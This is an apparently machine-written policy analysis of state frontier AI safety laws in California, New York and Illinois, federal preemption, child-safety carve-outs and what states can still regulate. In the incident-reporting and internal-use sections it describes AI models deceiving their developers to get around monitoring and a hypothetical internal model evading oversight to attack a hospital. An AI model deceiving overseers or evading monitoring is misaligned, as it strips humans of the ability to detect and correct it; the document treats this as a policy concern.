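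### Why did the sponsors add child protection?

The Utah and Tennessee bills were both written from SB 53's template, but each adds a child protection plan. The executive order came after SB 53 and before these two bills. A sponsor who wanted to keep frontier duties alive could have added child safety in the hope that the carve-out for it would cover the whole bill. This explanation is consistent with how Utah's drafters adapted the child plan from the frontier plan, and with Doris's presentation, in which he cited the carve-outs as a point in the bill's favour.

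The sponsors gave other reasons. On the House floor, Fiefia told the story of a teenager named Adam who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He alleged that the company had rushed the product out and ignored its own safety protocols. Fiefia used the story to argue for the bill's central duty, to publish a safety plan and follow it, as well as for its provisions on children.

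Yager and Zachary cited public opinion and lawsuits. In a press release carried in the Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths* (2026), Yager said that Tennessee families were worried about AI's effects on their children. The release cited a 2025 suit by the parents of a 16-year-old, who alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and a 2024 case over the death of a 14-year-old. It also cited a February poll of 503 likely voters, 90 per cent of whom thought it important for Tennessee to have laws protecting children from harm by AI. In the same poll, 88 per cent supported making developers adopt safety protocols, but that question combined critical risks with protecting children, so the result doesn't show how many respondents cared about each.

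None of the three has said on record that he added child protection to fit a carve-out. Zachary came closest when he told the House committee that the drafters had tried not to override federal action, but he was talking about the clause on federal compliance. The lack of such a statement is only weak evidence that they had other motives, since a sponsor gains nothing by describing a child safety provision as a legal tactic.

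The sponsors were also open about the catastrophic-risk half. Tennessee's press release warned that AI could soon help people create biological weapons, and an opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) defended Utah's bill as a way to prepare for bad actors using AI to harm the public. Because Fiefia, Yager and Zachary stated both subjects openly, they were bundling them rather than relabelling, as Vermont's legislators did with their nuclear law.

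Public alarm is enough to explain why states included child protection, though the carve-out may have made the choice more attractive. The alarm predated the order, which Trump signed in December 2025. Parents were suing chatbot companies in 2024, and California and New York both had laws on companion chatbots before he signed it. States were also already passing many AI laws by then. TACIR cites a Stanford count of 150 AI-related bills passed in 2025.

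### What made legislators drop catastrophic risk?

The timing in Tennessee suggests that the White House's telephone call led to the removal of the catastrophic-risk duties from the Senate bill. Zachary filed a bill with the full duties six weeks after the executive order. The White House published its framework on March 20, and five days later the House Commerce Committee backed the duties by 20 votes to 0. By then, NetChoice had told senators that the duties fell outside the exception and might lead to a federal lawsuit. The Senate bill kept the duties until the day the White House called, and the sponsor gave the call as the reason for removing them.

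The carve-out still seems to have influenced which parts survived. In both Tennessee and Nebraska, the final bill covered chatbots and left out frontier models, which is roughly the line the administration drew in December. Utah is a partial exception because the White House rejected the whole bill there instead of asking for cuts. Perhaps officials changed tactics between February and April, after publishing a framework for what states might keep. But the White House may have spared child safety duties in both the order and the Tennessee bill because opposing them is unpopular. In that case, public alarm about chatbots explains both the carve-out and the surviving text, and the carve-out itself had less influence than it appears.

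Funding threats explain less outside Missouri. Neither Yager nor Utah's speaker mentioned broadband money when explaining what happened to their bills. Legislators may still have had the threat in mind, since the order was public and NetChoice had warned them about its lawsuits. Nicola pointed out to his colleagues that Texas had passed AI laws without losing any funding.

MultiState concludes that legislatures are turning to companion chatbots as a safer subject for legislation because the executive order exempts child safety. Its April map shows some states with new companion chatbot laws and others with bills still pending. But public alarm alone would be expected to produce more chatbot laws, so the increase is weak evidence of the carve-out's effect. Frontier laws are a better indicator because the order gave states a reason not to write them. By the summer of 2026, the three main ones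 were in California, New York and Illinois, all states where Democrats control the government. In the Republican states that the White House contacted, no frontier bill is known to have passed with its catastrophic-risk duties intact.

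## Which catastrophic risks can a state still reach through the spared categories?

If Congress preempted the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, those states would have to pursue the same goals through the kinds of state law Congress had spared. A state could still protect employees who report dangers, and it could probably require filters on the chatbots its residents use. It would find it much harder to address risks that arise before a company releases a model, or that come from a model the company keeps to itself.

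### What the three frontier laws require

The three laws share most of their wording, which comes from SB 53. They place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, each of which must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerously capable, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally.

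When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. All three laws forbid materially false statements about these risks.

The California text in AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differ more on reporting and checking.

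| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and risk assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the plan from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filing on ownership and contacts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
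| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

In all three states, a company has only 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident puts lives at imminent risk.

Most kinds of critical safety incident involve harm that has already happened. A company must report stolen weights or a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The company must report this even if nobody has been harmed, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

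The audit is what sets Illinois apart, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. But the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the company's safety plan is strong enough.

California and Illinois protect employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk even if their employer has broken no law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally and monthly updates on what the company has done in response.

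None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, because it makes companies disclose information without letting the state decide "which models or outputs are good or bad". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks, but the amended Act contains no such ban. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which a senator proposed in May 2026, would add minimum standards for the published plans.

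The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair argument for modest laws, but it also means that a state trying to rebuild these duties through the spared categories would be starting from light ones.

### Child safety, general law and lawsuits

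Federal drafts most often spare child safety laws, generally applicable laws, tort claims, state procurement, data centre siting and rules on deployed products, though the list varies by draft. No court has interpreted any of these AI carve-outs, so the answers in the next two tables are predictions.

| Duty | Child safety law | Generally applicable law | Tort claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, for chatbots that minors use. Loses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. | Partly. Deception law can hold a company to a plan it chooses to publish. Loses the duty to publish one. | No. A jury can judge the company's precautions, but only after an injury. |
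| Risk assessment | Yes, for harm to minors. Loses tests for mass-casualty risks. | Partly, as a duty on every hazardous business. Loses tests designed for AI. | No. Failure to test can be evidence of carelessness. |
| Incident reports | Yes, for harm to minors. Loses theft and deceptive models. | Partly, as a duty to report serious accidents of any kind. Loses warnings that come before an accident. | No. Facts may emerge during a lawsuit. |
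| Audits | Yes, of the child safety plan. Loses checks on catastrophic risk. | Partly, as security audits for all large companies. Loses checks on how models behave. | No. An insurer might demand one. |
| Whistleblower protection | Partly, for reports about minors. Loses other dangers. | Yes, for employees in every industry. Loses little. | Partly. An employee can sue after losing the job. |
| Weight security | No. Theft has little to do with children. | Partly, as a data security duty on all companies. Loses precautions matched to a model's dangers. | Partly. Victims can sue over careless security after the harm. |
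| Checks on internal use | No. Children do not use the model. | Partly, through whistleblower and workplace safety law. Loses regular reports to the state. | Partly, after the harm. |

A child safety bill can contain almost every frontier duty if its sponsor also keeps public safety in the text. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combines a public safety and child protection plan with incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection. The Tennessee bill has the same title, but legislators there removed the public safety half. Without that half, the remaining duties concern consumer chatbots. A company could avoid them by keeping minors off its service or selling only to businesses, so they may not cover its most dangerous model.

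General law works best for protecting whistleblowers. A state could protect any employee who reports a serious danger to the public, whether at a chemical plant or an AI company, and a court would have little reason to say that the law singled out AI. But many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a violation of law, and as Bullock points out, legal AI development could create serious risks. If Congress removed the frontier laws, companies would have fewer rules to violate, so these whistleblower laws would protect fewer reports.

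State laws against deceptive business practices could replace the ban on false safety statements. Smokers in Maine used such a law to sue the makers of "light" cigarettes. California's legislature found that the major AI developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so a state would have promises to enforce. But without a duty to publish, a company worried about lawsuits could make its plan vaguer or withdraw it.

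The threat of a tort claim can make a company more careful before anyone is hurt, but the threat weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company has $20 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

- expected damage = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion
- expected liability = 0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million

The company expects to pay for only 2 per cent of the damage it expects to cause. If it considered only its own losses, it would refuse to spend $50 million on a precaution that eliminated the risk, even though the precaution would be worth twenty times that amount to society. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers have limited funds too, and a law requiring only AI developers to buy it would probably not count as generally applicable.

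Victims would also have to prove that the model caused their injuries. Published plans and audit reports could help them do so, and Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in court. Preempting the frontier laws could therefore weaken tort claims even if Congress expressly preserved the right to sue.

### Purchasing, siting and product rules

| Duty | State procurement | Data centre siting | Rules on deployed products |
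|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, as a contract term. Loses companies that do not sell to the state. | Partly, as a plan for the site. Loses risks from the model. | Yes, for risks after release. Loses training and internal use. |
| Risk assessment | Yes, for the model the state buys. Loses the company's other models. | Partly, for fire, noise, water and power. Loses what the model can do. | Yes, for the released product. Loses the chance to act before release. |
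| Incident reports | Yes, as notice to the customer. Loses incidents involving other models. | Partly, for accidents and break-ins. Loses incidents elsewhere. | Yes, for released models. Loses incidents during development. |
| Audits | Yes, as a customer's right to inspect. Loses companies that refuse the contract. | Partly, as building inspections. Loses the company's work on models. | Yes, of filters and records of misuse. Probably loses training records. |
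| Whistleblower protection | Partly, for staff working on the contract. Loses other employees. | No. Placement has little to do with employment. | Partly, for reports about released products. Loses reports about unreleased ones. |
| Weight security | Partly, for the model supplied. Loses the company's other models. | Partly, as guards and locks. Loses protection against hackers. | Partly, for models already on sale. Loses unreleased weights. |
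| Checks on internal use | Unlikely, because the state is not buying that model. | No. Placement does not control how staff use a model. | No, because there is no released product. |

A state could write most of the frontier duties into its purchasing contracts, and the market participant doctrine would protect ordinary conditions on what it buys. It could also ask for more than the frontier laws do, such as a minimum security standard. But a company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract and keep selling to everyone else. If a state refused to deal with a company because of models the state was not buying, a court might treat the policy as regulation. Several states buying together would have more influence, though only over companies that wanted their business.

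Siting powers cover where a company puts a data centre and how the building affects its surroundings. A state could refuse to allow any data centres, much as California refused new nuclear plants. But the company could then train its model in another state and offer it to the first state's residents over the internet. A permit that banned training without an approved safety plan would be preempted, because under a functional test it would be a rule on model development.

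States have the most room to regulate deployed products. A state could require companies to screen dangerous requests, suspend accounts and report misuse. Requiring risk assessments before release is harder, because the June 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act, treated safety evaluation before release as part of development. A state might instead require test results within 30 days after release. The state would still get much of the information, but the public would already have had access to the model for up to a month. If the company had let people download the weights, it could not recall the copies.

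### When someone steals the weights

Hackers who copy a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer cannot get the copy back. The frontier laws address this danger mainly by requiring developers to describe in their published plans how they protect unreleased weights.

The mid-2025 versions of the California and New York bills would have required developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Under the enacted laws, a theft of weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Months could pass between the theft and the first death or injury, and the state might not learn of the theft in that time.

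A general data security law is the best substitute that applies before model weights are stolen. States already require many businesses to protect personal information, but these requirements do not usually cover model weights. A new law could cover any digital file whose theft would endanger the public. However, a court might decide that the law was not really general if AI developers were almost the only companies with such files.

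Purchasing contracts could require strong security against the theft of model weights, though a developer might apply it only to the model it sold to the state. Siting permits could require guards and access controls at data centres, which would help against an intruder or a dishonest employee on site, but not against someone attacking the network from abroad. Child safety law would not help, and product rules do not cover weights that the company has not released. Criminal law can punish the thieves if the authorities can find them, while a tort claim can be brought only after an injury.

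### When a customer wants a biological weapon

Product rules are much more useful when the danger comes from a customer asking a released model for help with a biological weapon. A state could require the company offering the model to block such requests, check who uses its more advanced biology tools and alert the authorities to suspicious behaviour. These measures can work before anyone makes a weapon. Because the company can build them into the software around the model, a court would have less reason to treat them as rules on training.

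Filters depend on the company controlling access to the model. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model without them. The remaining safeguards would be to train the model differently or not to publish it, and the federal draft placed both decisions in the preempted category.

State borders also limit what a state can prevent. Illinois could require filters on models offered to its residents, but someone in Indiana might use an unfiltered version and cause an outbreak that spreads to Illinois. A company might prefer to use the same filters nationwide, as cigarette makers did with fire-safe paper, but Illinois could not count on that.

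The other categories add little protection. A child safety rule could make a chatbot refuse to discuss weapons with minors, but not with adults. Purchasing conditions might improve the model sold to state agencies without changing the one sold to the public. A tort suit would come only after an attack, and the company would argue that the attacker was to blame. Such suits would be even harder to win if Congress adopted the White House framework's limit on penalising developers for other people's crimes.

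A state could instead intervene outside AI law, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Screening might stop a weapon whether or not its maker had used AI, and a federal bar on AI regulation would not obviously affect the requirement. Screening would miss people who obtained their materials elsewhere, but requiring it seems a better use of a state's remaining powers than trying to present biological weapons as a child safety problem.

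### When the company never releases the model

A company might use a powerful model only for its own research. If that model evaded monitoring and attacked a hospital's computers, patients could die even though the company had never offered anyone a product.

The frontier laws do more to address this risk before harm occurs than any of the substitutes would. A company's safety plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments and report some kinds of deceptive behaviour even when nobody is hurt. These duties could give officials a warning, but the laws do not let officials order the company to stop using the model.

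Most of the spared categories don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, because children are not using it, the state is not buying it, and there is no deployed product to regulate. A state might argue that giving a model to thousands of employees counts as deployment, but its own frontier law would undermine the argument, because all three laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A siting permit could regulate the building, but officials would not learn from it what the model was doing inside.

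A general whistleblower law is the only substitute likely to produce a specific warning before the harm. It works only if an employee notices the danger, understands it and is willing to speak, and employees might not notice if the model hides its behaviour. Tort law may deter a company more strongly here than in the biological weapon case, since no customer stands between the company and the victims. Even so, a court would normally act only after the attack, and the company might not have enough money to pay for the damage.

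### Does safety work have to happen during development?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* that states cannot protect people properly if they may regulate only the later stages. It says that developers control a model's training data, fine-tuning and safety techniques, and that "All core safety work happens here". A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or change the weights. ARI describes the three frontier laws as "development-level laws by necessity", because only developers have the information the laws require them to disclose.

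*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, the reply to Bullock, argues instead that companies can meet many duties in the finished product. Most of its examples concern consumer products, and it accepts that a few state frontier safety laws regulate model development. The two sides therefore disagree more about chatbots than about laws like SB 53.

ARI overstates its case when it says that training a chatbot differently is the only way to comply with laws against encouraging suicide. A filter can block a harmful answer and direct the user to a crisis line. ARI also separates developers from deployers more sharply than the frontier industry does. A company that trains a model often sells it directly to the public, so a state can impose product duties on a company that has access to the weights.

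Its argument about information is stronger. Somebody has to test a model to find out which dangerous tasks it can perform, and the results are most useful before the company decides whether to release it. Filters also don't protect against the theft of weights before release. They could restrict what employees do with an internal model, but a state limited to rules on deployed products could not require them there. Product rules can therefore handle much of the biological weapon case, but the other two cases need duties that apply during development.

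Under a functional test, a state's product rule could survive preemption only if it also left companies a practical way to comply after training. For some catastrophic risks, waiting until after training may not be the safest approach.

### Could federal rules do better?

Preempting the state laws need not leave a gap if Congress replaces them with good federal duties. Bullock argues for such duties because he thinks AI could create extremely serious national security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. He says the federal government would have to manage these risks because it is responsible for national security and has far more expertise and money than any state. A competent regulator takes a long time to build, so he argues that Congress should start now.

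The argument applies particularly well to the theft of model weights. American intelligence agencies are more likely than a state emergency office to know that a foreign government is trying to steal a model. Federal agencies are also better placed to test for dangerous biological knowledge, which they may not be able to share with states. Even Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said, when he signed his state's law, that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reports.

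The draft Great American AI Act would have improved on the state laws in several ways, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so a company would have had to report a theft even if no one had been hurt. Its definition of catastrophic risk dropped the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. Auditors would have started within a year of enactment and returned every six months. They would have assessed whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it had complied with the law.

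The draft was weaker in other respects. Its definition of an incident left out models that deceive their developers, the one warning sign that the state laws make companies report before anyone is harmed. Like California, it allowed 15 days for most incident reports instead of 72 hours. It also excluded frontier developers with revenue of $50 million or less, although the state laws apply some duties to frontier developers of any size. Its whistleblower section protected only people who reported violations of federal law, which Bullock calls a serious defect. He also found it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate.

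The federal draft would have made auditors immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to a summary from Rep. Obernolte's office. Bullock thinks that under the Illinois law, only the uncertain risk of being sued would discourage lenient audits. The federal draft would have removed that risk and relied on licensing to keep auditors honest. That could work under an active regulator, but Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have run the system, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

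On balance, federal rules could cover these risks better than the states do. But Congress could get most of that benefit without preempting state laws, by setting federal minimum standards. States could then keep whistleblower protections and incident duties stronger than the federal ones, though companies would have to duplicate some paperwork.

### What federal law requires now

No federal statute requires frontier developers to publish safety plans, undergo audits or report catastrophic-risk incidents. Saxena reported that a House committee had approved a bill with such duties by September, but Congress has not passed that bill or the later proposals. Federal criminal law forbids making biological weapons and stealing trade secrets, but those laws apply to the attacker or the thief and do not specify what precautions an AI developer must take.

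In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary programme in which developers can share models with the government before release. According to Bullock, the National Security Agency leads the programme, which evaluates what the models could do in a cyberattack. The programme does not replace the state duties on internal use or biological risk.

The federal government can act more forcefully than states in an emergency. On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to let foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. No state has shown that it could act so quickly against a model it considered dangerous. But Bullock describes the decision as a hurried use of powers that Congress had not designed for AI, with no due process for the company and possibly no sound legal basis.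 Such an order can stop one model, but it doesn't require any developer to look for further problems.

For now, the main binding duties on catastrophic risk come from California, the only one of the three states whose law is already in force. The law has effects beyond the state because a company must publish its plan online and apply it to all its frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. New York's duties begin on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's law takes effect the same day. Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, so a federal law passed in 2027 could preempt the audit requirement before any company had to comply.
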